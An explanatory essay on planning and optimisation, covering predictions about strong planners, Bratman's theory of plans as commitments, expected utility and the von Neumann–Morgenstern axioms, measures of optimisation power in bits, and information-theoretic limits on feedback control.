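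Bylander thought his results were discouraging for anyone hoping to build a planner that works in every domain. He argued that no creature has time for computations that take this long. This seems right about guarantees, but we can infer little from it about ordinary problems, and he accepted that a method can be useful if it solves most cases quickly. Counting bits doesn't show how hard planning is either, since, as Legg objected, a 20-bit plan may be easy or hard to find.

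### Predicting the win but not the move

It is easier to predict that a strong planner will reach its goal than which actions it will take. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Optimization* that someone playing against Deep Blue can confidently predict that Deep Blue will win, but not which moves it will make or what the final position will be. In billiards, by contrast, you have to work out every collision to predict where the balls will stop.

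Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* makes a stronger version of this claim. An agent is *instrumentally efficient* relative to you if its strategy always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. A strong chess program is efficient relative to an ordinary player. If it makes a move that looks like a mistake, you should conclude that the move is better than it looks or that your alternative has a flaw. You might describe a weak program by its habits, such as moving its pawns often, but according to Arbital, the only reliable description of a strong enough program's moves is that they lead to winning.

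This gives a quick way to test predictions about powerful planners. If someone predicts that a machine devoted to making paperclips will follow a certain plan, and you can think of another that makes more paperclips, the prediction is probably wrong. But the test assumes that the planner is efficient, which is a strong assumption. According to Arbital, even the best chess programs aren't efficient relative to all humans, and Zahavy and colleagues describe puzzles that people can solve but strong engines can't. The idea doesn't apply to companies either, since their share prices often rise when they abandon a mistake that many investors had noticed years before.

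A reader of Arbital's page on consequentialist reasoning raised a good objection. Mikhail Tal was famous for daring attacks and Tigran Petrosian for an almost impenetrable defence. The reader imagined two superhuman programs, UberTal and UberPetrosian, and an expert who could beat neither but could tell them apart by their play. The reader suggested that their styles might then be a second reliable description of their moves.

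Real engines play differently from one another. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) notes that AlphaZero excited chess players with its unusual style as well as its strength. FireFather's *sim03* compared the moves that dozens of engines chose in 2,000 positions. Stockfish 15 agreed with the slightly older Stockfish 14.1 only 64 per cent of the time, and Leela Chess Zero agreed with its closest match 56 per cent of the time. But these figures don't show that a person could recognise either engine by its moves, and engines may often disagree because several moves are about equally good.

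The experiment by Zahavy and colleagues comes closer to the reader's example. They trained a team of AlphaZero players, rewarding all of them for winning and all but one also for reaching positions that the others didn't. The players differed in how they castled, how they arranged their pawns and which openings they were good at. The best of them was 30 Elo points stronger than the original AlphaZero. Choosing among the team's suggestions gave a 50-point advantage over the original, enough to score about 57 per cent against it. A program can therefore have a recognisable style and still play at a superhuman level. Most of the team weren't playing purely to win, because of the extra reward. But ordinary AlphaZero players trained from different random starting points also differed enough to solve more puzzles together than one could alone.

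The objection refutes the claim that winning is the only useful description, but not a weaker version of it. Chess ranks outcomes only as wins, draws and losses, so many moves tie. cosmobobak, who wrote a highly ranked chess engine, observes that one kind of perfect player would never turn a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, and would choose arbitrarily among the remaining moves. UberTal could always choose the most aggressive of these without worsening its result. An expert could then predict its style, but could never predict a move that made the result worse. Style also needn't fade as programs improve, because even perfect players would have ties to break.

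Ties between moves matter because real opponents make mistakes. Two moves may both keep a draw against perfect play, but one may lead to a position that most opponents will misplay. Minimax treats the moves as equal because it assumes the opponent always finds the best reply. cosmobobak expects that a program that looked for moves likely to cause mistakes would do better against Stockfish than a perfect minimax player.

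### Plans as commitments

A chess program can search again on every turn and drop the line it preferred a move earlier for even a tiny improvement. People who treated their plans this way would struggle to manage an ordinary week. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) built a rival account of planning around this difference, in which intentions are parts of larger plans. These plans are incomplete when we adopt them, and they organise what we do later, alone and with others.

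In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned the theory into a design for artificial agents. They use the word "plan" only for something an agent has decided to do, and call a method a recipe. Someone who plans to read a certain book today must still work out how to get it. They can decide later between the library and the bookshop, and needn't choose a credit card until they pay. A plan also rules out other plans that conflict with it. Someone who intends to pay for the book in cash can't also plan to spend all their cash at lunch. If they have only decided to buy the book, they still can, because they might pay by card.

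Plans can do this only if they are fairly stable. In the 1988 design, a filter discards options that conflict with existing plans, and a separate mechanism lets through those that seem important enough. Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, a robot on her way to replace the picture tube of a broken computer display. If she arrives to find that someone has merely turned the contrast down, she should obviously change her plan. If she could repair the old tube instead, which would be slightly better, working this out may take more time than it saves, in which case she would have done better to replace the tube as planned and go on to her next job.

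No design can always reconsider at the right time. A robot will miss some good opportunities if it rarely reconsiders and waste time if it often does. Bratman and colleagues add that if a robot reconsidered only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change, it wouldn't need to reconsider at all, because it could switch plans whenever the question came up.

Limits on thinking time explain much of what the picture of planning as search leaves out. A planner that could think instantly and effortlessly would lose nothing by reviewing every option at every moment. It also wouldn't need to leave its plans incomplete, because it could work out in advance what to do in every situation that might arise. Search can take these limits into account by treating thinking as an action that uses up limited time. Many chess programs search to depth two, then three, then four, so that they have a reasonable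 move ready whenever time runs out. People seem to do something similar. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that how long online players think reflects how much they stand to gain from it.

Coordination is harder to explain this way. Two friends want to meet for lunch, have no way to contact each other, and like two cafés equally. Each could think forever without finding a reason to choose one café over the other. If they agreed yesterday on the café by the station, each can predict where the other will go, so an ordinary search will lead them both to keep the agreement. But the agreement is useful because it settled a question that more thinking could not have, so even planners with unlimited time would have a use for commitments.

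Bratman also holds, more controversially, that a person who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up, and that ignoring this is irrational (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*). *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) asks why this should be a rule of rationality, and whether a planner who thought about it would go on accepting it. The hardest case for Bratman is one in which nobody else is relying on the plan, a slightly better option has turned up, and comparing the two takes no effort. On the search picture, the planner should switch. The 1988 paper seems to agree, since it counts Rosie's failure to reconsider as a mistake when thinking would have taken little effort and the new option was better.

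## Two gambles: why uncertain plans need more than a ranking

A chess program that predicts the best reply to every move can choose using only a ranking of outcomes, because each option then has one predicted result. Most plans outside chess have several possible results. In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Alex Altair gave an example with five outcomes, ranked A < B < C < D < E. You are in C and have two plans. The cautious plan has a 30 per cent chance of taking you to B and a 70 per cent chance of taking you to D. The bold plan has a 40 per cent chance of taking you to A and a 60 per cent chance of taking you to E.

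The ranking doesn't determine which plan is better. For that you need a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number. You multiply each outcome's number by its probability under the plan, and the sum is the plan's *expected utility*.

| Utilities of A, B, C, D, E | Cautious plan | Bold plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| −2, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

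All three rows rank the outcomes in the same order, yet the plans tie in the top row, the bold plan wins in the middle one and the cautious plan wins in the bottom one. Someone who switches from the cautious plan to the bold one gains a 60 per cent chance of E, but their chance of getting at least B drops from 100 to 60 per cent, and their chance of at least D from 70 to 60. The switch is worthwhile only if the step from D to E is large enough compared with the steps below it. A ranking is enough only when one plan is at least as likely as the other to reach every level. For example, the cautious plan beats a plan with a 40 per cent chance of B and a 60 per cent chance of D, whatever numbers we assign to the outcomes, as long as their order stays the same.

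Optimisation power, the measure in bits, does give an answer from the ranking. If all five outcomes are equally likely in the baseline, the cautious plan scores about 1.02 bits on average and the bold plan about 1.39, in every row of the table. But this works only because the measure adds numbers that the ranking doesn't contain. It values the outcomes from A to E at 0, 0.32, 0.74, 1.32 and 2.32 bits, based on how unlikely the baseline is to produce an outcome at least as good. Suppose instead that the baseline probabilities from A to E are 50, 20, 15, 5 and 10 per cent. The cautious plan then scores higher, at about 2.2 bits to 2.0, although your preferences haven't changed.

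An ordering can therefore describe which way the world has moved, but a planner facing risk needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. A reader replied to Altair that a planner only has to produce an action, which it could do without comparing the plans, for instance by picking one at random. That is true, but such a planner would choose the same way whether A was a minor nuisance or a death.

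### Getting numbers from gambles

The numbers come from preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains this with someone who would most like a holiday in Cardiff, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer them either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until they like both offers equally. If that happens when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. That puts Bangkok at 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or at 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5.

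Both scales represent the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. On either scale, the gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff. Only such ratios of differences are meaningful. The numbers also can't be compared between people, since one person may love Cardiff while another only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

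In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that this method works for all gambles at once if a person's preferences meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if one gamble is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
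- *Continuity*: if an outcome ranks between two others, some lottery between those two is exactly as good as getting it for certain.
- *Independence*: if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when both are mixed with the same chance of something else.

A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The theorem starts from a ranking of gambles, which contains much more information than a ranking of outcomes. It shows that the person chooses as if they calculated expected utilities, not that they actually do so.

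People object to each of the conditions. Continuity implies that you would risk any outcome, however bad, for a small gain if the chance of the bad outcome were low enough. Many people say they would never accept a chance of dying in return for $10, but the same people accept a small one when they cross a road to pick up a $10 note.

Independence has a better-known counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Suppose you will draw one of 100 tickets. You can have $2,400 whatever you draw, or a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the certain $2,400. Now suppose those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option. The choice is then between 34 chances of $2,400 and 33 chances of $2,500, and many of the same people prefer the $2,500. No utility function fits both choices. The preference for certainty requires

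$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and the other preference requires the reverse.

One response is that winning nothing feels worse after you have turned down a sure win, so it is a different outcome and should get a different number. This removes the conflict, but you could justify almost any choice this way. The philosopher Lara Buchak instead changes the rule, letting the weight of an outcome depend on what else might have happened. A planner who follows her theory doesn't maximise expected utility, but still needs numbers for the outcomes.

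A common argument for the four conditions is that anyone who violates them can be exploited. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, sets out a version for advanced AI. According to this argument, someone could offer any system that doesn't maximise expected utility a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss, so we should expect capable systems to behave as if they maximise it. The argument is clearest for circular preferences. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will swap A for B, B for C, and then C plus a little money for A, which leaves them with A again and less money.

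### When preferences are incomplete

The argument is weaker against people who have no preference between some options. A patient offered one treatment that gives twenty more years at 70 per cent quality of life and another that gives fifteen more at 90 per cent may be unable to say that either is better. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would choose whichever option improved slightly. The patient may still be unable to say which is better if the second treatment offered an extra month.

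If a preference is whatever someone chooses, such gaps can't exist, because the patient will end up with one treatment or the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead see a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, and many of them think rationality doesn't require a judgement about every pair. They usually require only that one could fill in the gaps without breaking the other conditions.

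One can represent incomplete preferences by several utility functions, and say that a person prefers one plan to another only when all the functions agree. Suppose you can't decide between the numbers in the lower two rows of the table. You then have no preference between the bold plan and the cautious one, because the middle row favours the bold plan and the bottom row favours the cautious one. You prefer the cautious plan to staying in C, because in both rows the cautious plan is worth 2.4 and C is worth 2. You have no preference between the bold plan and staying in C, because the bold plan is worth 3.0 in the middle row and 1.6 in the bottom row.

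A series of swaps can leave such a person worse off. The patient might swap fifteen years and a month for the twenty-year treatment, and then swap that for fifteen years without the month. But they can avoid this by remembering what they gave up and refusing anything worse. The threat of exploitation gives them a reason to keep track of their past choices, but it doesn't obviously force them to rank every pair of options.

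### Putting utilities into the measure

If planners need utilities, perhaps a measure of optimisation should use them too, as Altair thought in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012). He imagined two processes that reach equally good outcomes and beat the same share of the baseline, so the ordinary measure gives them equal scores, even though one missed far better outcomes that were available. He tentatively proposed dividing the rate at which expected utility rises by its current value, so that a constant score would mean expected utility was growing exponentially.

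A percentage gain in utility depends on where zero is. A rise from 2 to 2.4 is a gain of 20 per cent. If you add 100 to every utility, which changes no preference, the same rise is a gain of about 0.4 per cent. Altair speculated that zero might be the point at which a system has no resources and can't do anything, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides no such point.

Yudkowsky had made a different suggestion in *Measuring Optimization Power*. If we know a utility function and the probable results of every plan, we can ask how unusual it would be for a plan to have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen plan's. Suppose there are 64 equally weighted plans, and all but the cautious and bold ones lead to B or worse. In the top row of the table, these two plans tie for best, so each scores $\log_2(64/2) = 5$ bits. In the middle row the bold plan scores 6 and the cautious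 plan 5, and in the bottom row these scores are reversed. The plan with the higher expected utility therefore gets the higher score, but the score doesn't reflect the size of its advantage. In the middle row, the bold plan would score 6 bits whether E was worth 5 or 5,000.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to keep the sizes by measuring each utility from the worst possible outcome. It asked what share of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and took the negative logarithm. With utilities from 0 to 4 and equal chances, E accounts for 4/10 of the total and scores about 1.3 bits. The trouble is that outcomes which never happen affect the result. If we list a catastrophe with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of occurring, the score for E rises to about 2.3 bits. (The post has such a catastrophe pushing scores toward zero, but they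 actually approach the original measure, so the utilities stop mattering.)

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connected utility to bits more directly. Imagine a code for reporting which outcome happened. If the code is efficient for a world in which outcome $x$ has probability $q(x)$, it uses $-\log_2 q(x)$ bits to report $x$. Wentworth picks probabilities that rise with utility:

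$$q(x) = \frac{2^{u(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes them add up to 1. Each extra unit of utility doubles the probability and shortens the report by one bit. The average length of the report is therefore

$$\log_2 Z - \text{expected utility}$$

and whoever maximises expected utility also minimises the average length. With utilities from 0 to 4, $Z$ is 31, so A takes about 4.95 bits to report and E about 0.95. Both plans average about 2.55. If E is worth 5, the bold plan's report is shorter by 0.6 bits, which is exactly its advantage in expected utility.

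That exactness is also why the bits don't measure optimisation. Doubling every utility doesn't change any preferences, but it raises the bold plan's advantage to 1.2 bits. In the original measure a bit always halves a probability, but here its meaning depends on an arbitrary unit. One commenter pointed out that the unit would mean something for a planner that only tends to choose better options, because larger differences in utility would make its choices more consistent. Another asked where such a planner's unit would come from, and nobody had an answer.

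Readers raised two further difficulties. The first is that someone who values every paperclip equally has no highest utility, but a description can't be shorter than zero bits. Wentworth replied that each description then needs infinitely many bits, but we can drop the infinite part they all share and compare the rest. For the second, a reader imagined a world with $2^{100}$ possible states, where someone hates a random quarter of them and likes the rest. Avoiding every hated state only narrows the possibilities from 100 bits to about 99.58. This is a fair objection to the idea that optimising always narrows the world to a small set of possible states, but it doesn't affect the equation, in which the difference between a liked and a hated state can be any number of bits, depending on the unit.

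Besides a score, Wentworth wanted a way to describe any maximiser of expected utility as making the world resemble a particular model of it. This description is possible because the average length of the report also equals the unpredictability of the outcomes plus a term for how far their real probabilities are from $q$.

### Six conditions that lead back to expected utility

Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who wrote *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, hoped for a theory of optimisation as useful as Claude Shannon's theory of information. Later in 2023 they listed what a measure based on utilities should be like. It should give an action a score that depends on the baseline, the utility function and the probabilities the action gives to each outcome, and it should meet these conditions:

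1. Small changes in any of these things change the score only slightly.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
3. Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change it either.
4. An action with the same expected utility as the baseline scores zero.
5. An action with a higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. If someone chooses between two actions by lot, the score is the average of the two actions' scores, weighted by their chances.
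7. The measure is interesting and not weird.

They proved that a measure meets the first six only if it has the form

$$\text{score} = k\,(U_{\text{action}} - U_{\text{baseline}})$$

where $U$ is expected utility and $k$ is a positive number that sets the unit. Condition 6 makes an action's score an average of scores for single outcomes. By condition 5, that average must rank all gambles just as expected utility does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then implies that the outcome scores are the utilities on another scale, and condition 4 puts their zero at the baseline's average.

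One commenter had suggested replacing bits with the number of standard deviations by which an action's expected utility exceeds the baseline's. With equal chances, both plans score 0.28 in the top row. The cautious plan scores 0.12 and the bold one 0.47 in the middle row, and 0.39 and 0 in the bottom row. These figures seem sensible, but they are expected utility with a particular choice of $k$. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel allowed that some subtler choice of $k$ might be interesting, so their result is strongly discouraging but not quite an impossibility proof.

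Yudkowsky's original measure fails conditions 1, 4 and 5. In the bottom row of the table, the bold plan and the baseline both have an expected utility of 1.6, yet the plan scores 1.39 bits. And if C gradually improves until it is as good as D, the score for reaching D suddenly drops from 1.32 bits to 0.74.

A reader questioned whether condition 5 is reasonable. If a dull job pays better than robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it, the condition requires the job to score higher, though the robbery is surely harder to pull off. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel saw the appeal of measuring difficulty, but one might also want to give credit only for achievements that are useful to the person.

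The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping condition 6. On his proposal, the score is the smallest disturbance of the baseline that would do at least as well as the action did. If an action changes a great deal but most of the changes don't raise expected utility, it gets no credit for them. With $p$ for the baseline and $p'$ for any distribution whose expected utility is at least as high as the action's, the score for an improvement is

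$$\min_{p'} \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{p'(x)}$$

An action that makes things worse has a negative score, and the size of that score is the smallest disturbance that would bring expected utility back to the baseline's level. The cautious and bold plans score about 0.06 bits each in the top row, 0.01 and 0.14 in the middle row, and 0.13 and 0 in the bottom row.

The drawback is that single outcomes no longer have their own scores. Suppose a good outcome has a 50 per cent chance in the baseline. Raising this to 90 per cent scores about 0.74 bits. If you toss a coin to decide whether to raise it or do nothing, the chance becomes 70 per cent and the score is about 0.13 bits, well below 0.37, the average of the scores for the two options. Shannon's theory has both a measure for single messages and an average over messages, but Garrabrant's proposal has a counterpart only for the average.

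The formula also gives infinitely many bits to an action that makes the best outcome certain, if the baseline gave any other outcome a chance. The robot that tidies a room with one chance in 2,048 of becoming tidy on its own would score infinitely many bits instead of 11. Swapping $p$ and $p'$ in the sum would bring its score back to 11. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say that other measures of disturbance are possible, so this problem may be easy to fix.

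### Whether optimisation needs utilities at all

By 2023 Altair had changed his mind and thought the search was misdirected. In his view, utility functions belong to agents because agents need them to choose between uncertain results, while optimisation is only movement up an ordering. Maximising utility is then one kind of optimisation, with extra structure. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he said he had never needed to put weights on the ordering when trying to understand optimisation.

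He gave natural selection as a process that moves up an ordering without weighing gambles, though he allowed that it might be possible to describe it as maximising some expected quantity. There is reason for his doubt, because selection can depend on the sizes of the numbers of offspring, not just their order. A plant that leaves two surviving offspring every year will have four descendants after two years. One that leaves three in a good year and one in a bad year will have three descendants after one good year and one bad year, so selection favours the steadier plant.

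A 2024 critique from AI Safety Camp, a research programme, argued that an ordering isn't enough even to say which of two agents optimises better. For example, one agent might get the best outcome half the time and the third best otherwise, while another gets the second best 99 per cent of the time and the fourth best otherwise. We can convert the ranks into bits and average them, but then we are maximising a numerical value, and it is unclear what we gained by starting with an ordering.

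The critique also describes a problem that arises without uncertainty, because someone has to choose when to assess the outcome. Suppose that on three successive days one agent keeps the world in D, while another takes it to A, then C, then E. The second agent wins if we compare their last or best days, but the first wins if we compare their worst or middle-ranking days. We can't average the days using only an ordering. Requiring every day to be at least as good as the one before would exclude any agent that accepts a loss now for a larger gain later. Altair's *Draft* on tools for measuring optimisation treats such a dip followed by a steep climb as a possible sign of an agent.

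Altair replied that he never combines the days, because only the latest state matters. If an agent values having experienced something, its memory of the experience is part of that state, so the ordering can reflect it. This works for a holiday that someone remembers. But people can also care whether a holiday they have forgotten was a happy one. If the holiday left no other trace, the present state is the same either way, and only a ranking of whole histories could distinguish a happy holiday from an unhappy one.

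## Setting a switch: how much steering information makes possible

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that saves the world in position 1 and destroys it in position 0. Nobody knows which position it is in now. If you can force the switch to 1, you remove uncertainty from something you care about. This may seem to break the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total disorder of an isolated system doesn't fall.

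*Entropy* measures this kind of uncertainty. If each possible state $x$ has probability $p(x)$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A switch equally likely to be at 0 or 1 has an entropy of 1 bit, and a switch certain to be at 1 has an entropy of zero. Forcing the switch to 1 therefore removes 1 bit of entropy.

At the level of individual particles, the laws of physics keep different pasts distinct. If the switch ends up at 1 whichever way it started, something else must carry the bit of information about where it started, such as a photon of waste heat. At room temperature, the heat must amount to at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Setting the switch moves one bit of entropy to the photon, whose state you don't care about, so the total entropy doesn't fall.

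Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes physical entropy from entropy *relative to a preference ordering*, which falls as the world moves into states that few others equal or outrank. This second entropy is optimisation power in bits with the sign reversed, and no law of physics stops it from falling. But if you cared as much about the exact state of every photon as about the switch, you would spoil one thing whenever you fixed another. He concludes that optimisation is possible only because our preferences ignore most of the world.

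### Flipping without looking

Now suppose you can only flip the switch or leave it alone. If it is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, it will remain so whatever you do. If you think it has an 80 per cent chance of being at 1, its entropy is about 0.72 bits, and stays the same whether you flip the switch or leave it. Tossing a coin to decide raises the entropy to 1 bit.

If you look first, you can leave the switch alone when it is at 1 and flip it when it is at 0, so it always ends at 1 and you gain a full bit. Flipping needn't produce any heat, but your memory of what you saw is now as uncertain to anyone else as the switch was. Clearing that memory for the next switch does have to produce heat.

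Suppose instead that the light is poor and you read the switch correctly 90 per cent of the time. If you act on what you see, the switch ends at 1 with a probability of 0.9. Its entropy is then

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

so you have gained about 0.53 bits. The look also gave you 0.53 bits of information. You began with 1 bit of uncertainty about the switch, and after either reading you had 0.47 bits left. This average fall in uncertainty is the *mutual information* between the switch and your reading.

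### The limit on feedback

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that this match reflects a general limit. A controller that observes a system before acting can reduce its entropy by at most

$$\Delta H \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the system's starting state and the controller's action, and $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the largest reduction in entropy any action could achieve without observing that state. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller reduce entropy by at most one bit more than a blind controller could.

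| What you can do | Best blind reduction | Information | Limit | Reduction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force the switch, without looking | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip or leave it, without looking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip or leave it, 90 per cent look | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Flip or leave it, perfect look | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) gives a short proof. Whenever the controller takes a particular action, it does just what a blind controller that always took that action would do, so it can't reduce the remaining uncertainty by more than $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$. The only other reduction is $I$, which comes from what the controller learned about the state beforehand.

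Looking changes the probabilities that the action works on, so $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ has to be the best blind result from any starting probabilities, not just the actual ones.

A controller may fall short of the limit. If the switch has an 80 per cent chance of starting at 1, a look that is right 90 per cent of the time provides about 0.36 bits of information, but acting on it reduces the switch's entropy by only 0.25 bits. A controller can also waste all its information. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a guide to the theorem, describes a game in which a computer picks five random binary digits and a player enters five of their own. If the two strings match, the computer outputs five zeros. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. A player who sees the computer's string and always enters its opposite has five bits of information but makes the output no less random.

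The game also shows that the limit applies to the total reduction in entropy, not to the reduction from each successive bit. A player who sees nothing can reduce the entropy of the output from 5 bits to about 4.94. Seeing four digits reduces it to 2.83, and seeing the fifth removes the remaining 2.83 bits. The theorem allows this because the first four digits removed so little. The best blind reduction from any starting probabilities is 1 bit, so the limit for a player who sees all five digits is 6 bits, and the player achieves 5.

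### Tortoises, fencers and requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) compares two ways of surviving an attack. A tortoise's shell protects the soft tissue inside from all kinds of bites and blows without having to detect them. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and meet each thrust with the right parry. Ashby, a British psychiatrist, was looking for what all forms of regulation have in common, and arrived at what he called the *law of requisite variety*.

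Imagine a table with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response. Each cell contains the outcome. Suppose that no outcome appears twice in a column, so that a regulator who always responds in the same way gets a different outcome for every disturbance. With nine disturbances and three responses, the regulator can't reduce the number of different outcomes below 9/3 = 3. In logarithms,

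$$V_{\text{outcomes}} \ge V_{\text{disturbances}} - V_{\text{responses}}$$

The switch that you can only flip or leave alone gives a table of this kind. It can start in either of two positions, so you need two responses to make it always end in the same one. Forcing the switch into a chosen position, wherever it started, gives the same outcome in both rows, which the simple version of the law excludes. Ashby covered such cases by subtracting a further term for disturbances that are blocked without any choice of response, the way a tortoise's shell blocks them.

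The law isn't true in general without this term, though people often quote it that way, as the claim that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the counterexample of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet copes with many different dangers.

Having many responses isn't enough either, since a blindfolded fencer knows as many parries as before but can't see which one to use. Ashby's entropy version accounts for this by subtracting only the part of the responses' variety that depends on the disturbance, which is the mutual information between responses and disturbance. With the blocking term included, his inequality has the same form as Touchette and Lloyd's. They gave the blocking term a precise meaning, as the best that a blind controller could do.

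### Plans with and without observation

One of Ashby's exercises concerns a butler who is expecting a guest but doesn't know which of three people it will be. Mr A drinks sherry or wine, Mrs B drinks gin or brandy, and Mr C drinks red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains only whisky, gin and sherry. If the butler has to pour a drink before the guest arrives, he can't be sure of pouring one the guest will like. If he can wait to see who it is, he can pour gin for Mrs B and sherry for either of the men.

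The butler can write down that rule in the morning. A plan can therefore be complete in advance and still use feedback, as long as it specifies what to do after each possible observation. Engineers call a plan *open-loop* if its actions don't depend on observing the system, and *closed-loop* if they do. A complete closed-loop plan is hard to write because of its size. Ten observations with two possible results each can produce 1,024 combinations. It is often easier to take one step, see what happened and plan again.

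The butler also doesn't need to know exactly who has arrived, only whether it is Mrs B. If the three guests are equally likely, identifying the guest takes about 1.6 bits, but knowing whether it is Mrs B takes only about 0.9. If Mrs B liked sherry too, he would need no information at all. Reaching a goal requires no information about the starting state when a single action works from every starting state that might occur. Earplugs, for example, reduce all sorts of noise without detecting any of it. Noise-cancelling headphones have to detect the sound and produce its opposite, but they can let voices through.

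Even a blind plan requires some knowledge. To force the switch to 1 without looking, you need to know that the lever works and that 1 is the position that saves the world. Touchette and Lloyd's $I$ doesn't count this knowledge, because it measures only information about the system's present state.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measured how much a successful way of acting reveals about an environment's rules. They considered an environment with $n$ states and $m$ possible actions in each, and assumed that every set of rules was equally likely beforehand. There are $m^n$ ways to assign one action to each state. By symmetry, each of these is equally likely to be the best, so finding out which one is best provides

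$$\log_2 m^n = n\log_2 m$$

bits about the rules. For a switch with two positions and two unlabelled buttons, that is 2 bits, one for the right button in each position. The result holds for any goal of collecting rewards that differ between states. But someone who pressed the right buttons by luck would act in the same way, so it doesn't settle whether capable agents must contain a world model.

Feedback matters most when disturbances keep arriving. Suppose the switch flips by itself at random, on average once an hour, and you can respond only by flipping it back. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, proved that you need information at least as fast as the switch's entropy would start to rise if you stopped. If the switch flips at a rate $\gamma$ and you want it in the right position a fraction $\rho$ of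 the time, you need at least

$$(2\rho - 1)\,\gamma\,\log_2\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

bits per unit of time. Keeping it right 90 per cent of the time takes about 2.5 bits an hour, and 99 per cent takes about 6.5. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the figure rises without limit.

The controller that achieves 90 per cent with the least information sometimes flips the switch when it is already right, about once for every nine hours the switch spends in the right position. It makes up for this by correcting errors faster. A controller that flips only when the switch is wrong has to distinguish the two positions more sharply, which takes more information. Accepting some wrong flips makes sense only if information is scarce, as it may be for bacteria. Leighton and colleagues cite an estimate that bacteria following a chemical trail use about a hundredth of a bit per second. They found that reversing direction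 is close to the best way to climb a gradient with so little information, and some species do move this way.

If you could force the switch to 1 instead of flipping it, you could keep it there by pushing the lever repeatedly without looking. This doesn't contradict the result, because a push moves the switch only when it is at 0. By Leighton and colleagues' definition, the change it makes therefore already carries information about the switch's position.

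### Certain of the wrong result

Suppose you always misread the switch. You leave it when it is at 0 and flip it when it is at 1, so it always ends at 0 and the world is destroyed. You have still reduced the switch's entropy by a full bit. Touchette and Lloyd count this controller as optimal, just like one that always reads correctly, but it scores zero bits by your preference ordering.

You can also move up a preference ordering without reducing entropy. If you know that the switch is at 0 and flip it, its entropy is zero before and after, but you have saved the world. Someone who shuffles a pack of cards before a game even wants entropy to rise, and needs no information about the cards to raise it. Touchette and Lloyd wrote that control requires more than limiting entropy, but that the ability to limit it is a prerequisite. This is true of keeping a system near a chosen state, their main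 interest, but not of every goal.

If we replaced entropy in the theorem with the chance of a good result, the limit would no longer help us measure the value of looking. The blind term would be the largest blind improvement possible from any starting point. If the switch happens to start at 0, a blind flip can raise the chance of saving the world from 0 to 1, and no controller could beat that. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis in another way, to a broader class of convex cost functions.

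### How much one observation can unlock

In *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock*, John Wentworth conjectured that each bit observed allows at most one more bit of optimisation. He measured optimisation by how much an observer could learn about a system's randomly chosen goal from the outcome alone. If you can only flip a switch or leave it, and you can't see its position first, it ends up at random whatever your goal was, so the observer learns nothing. If you can see it, you can set it as the goal requires, and the observer learns 1 bit.

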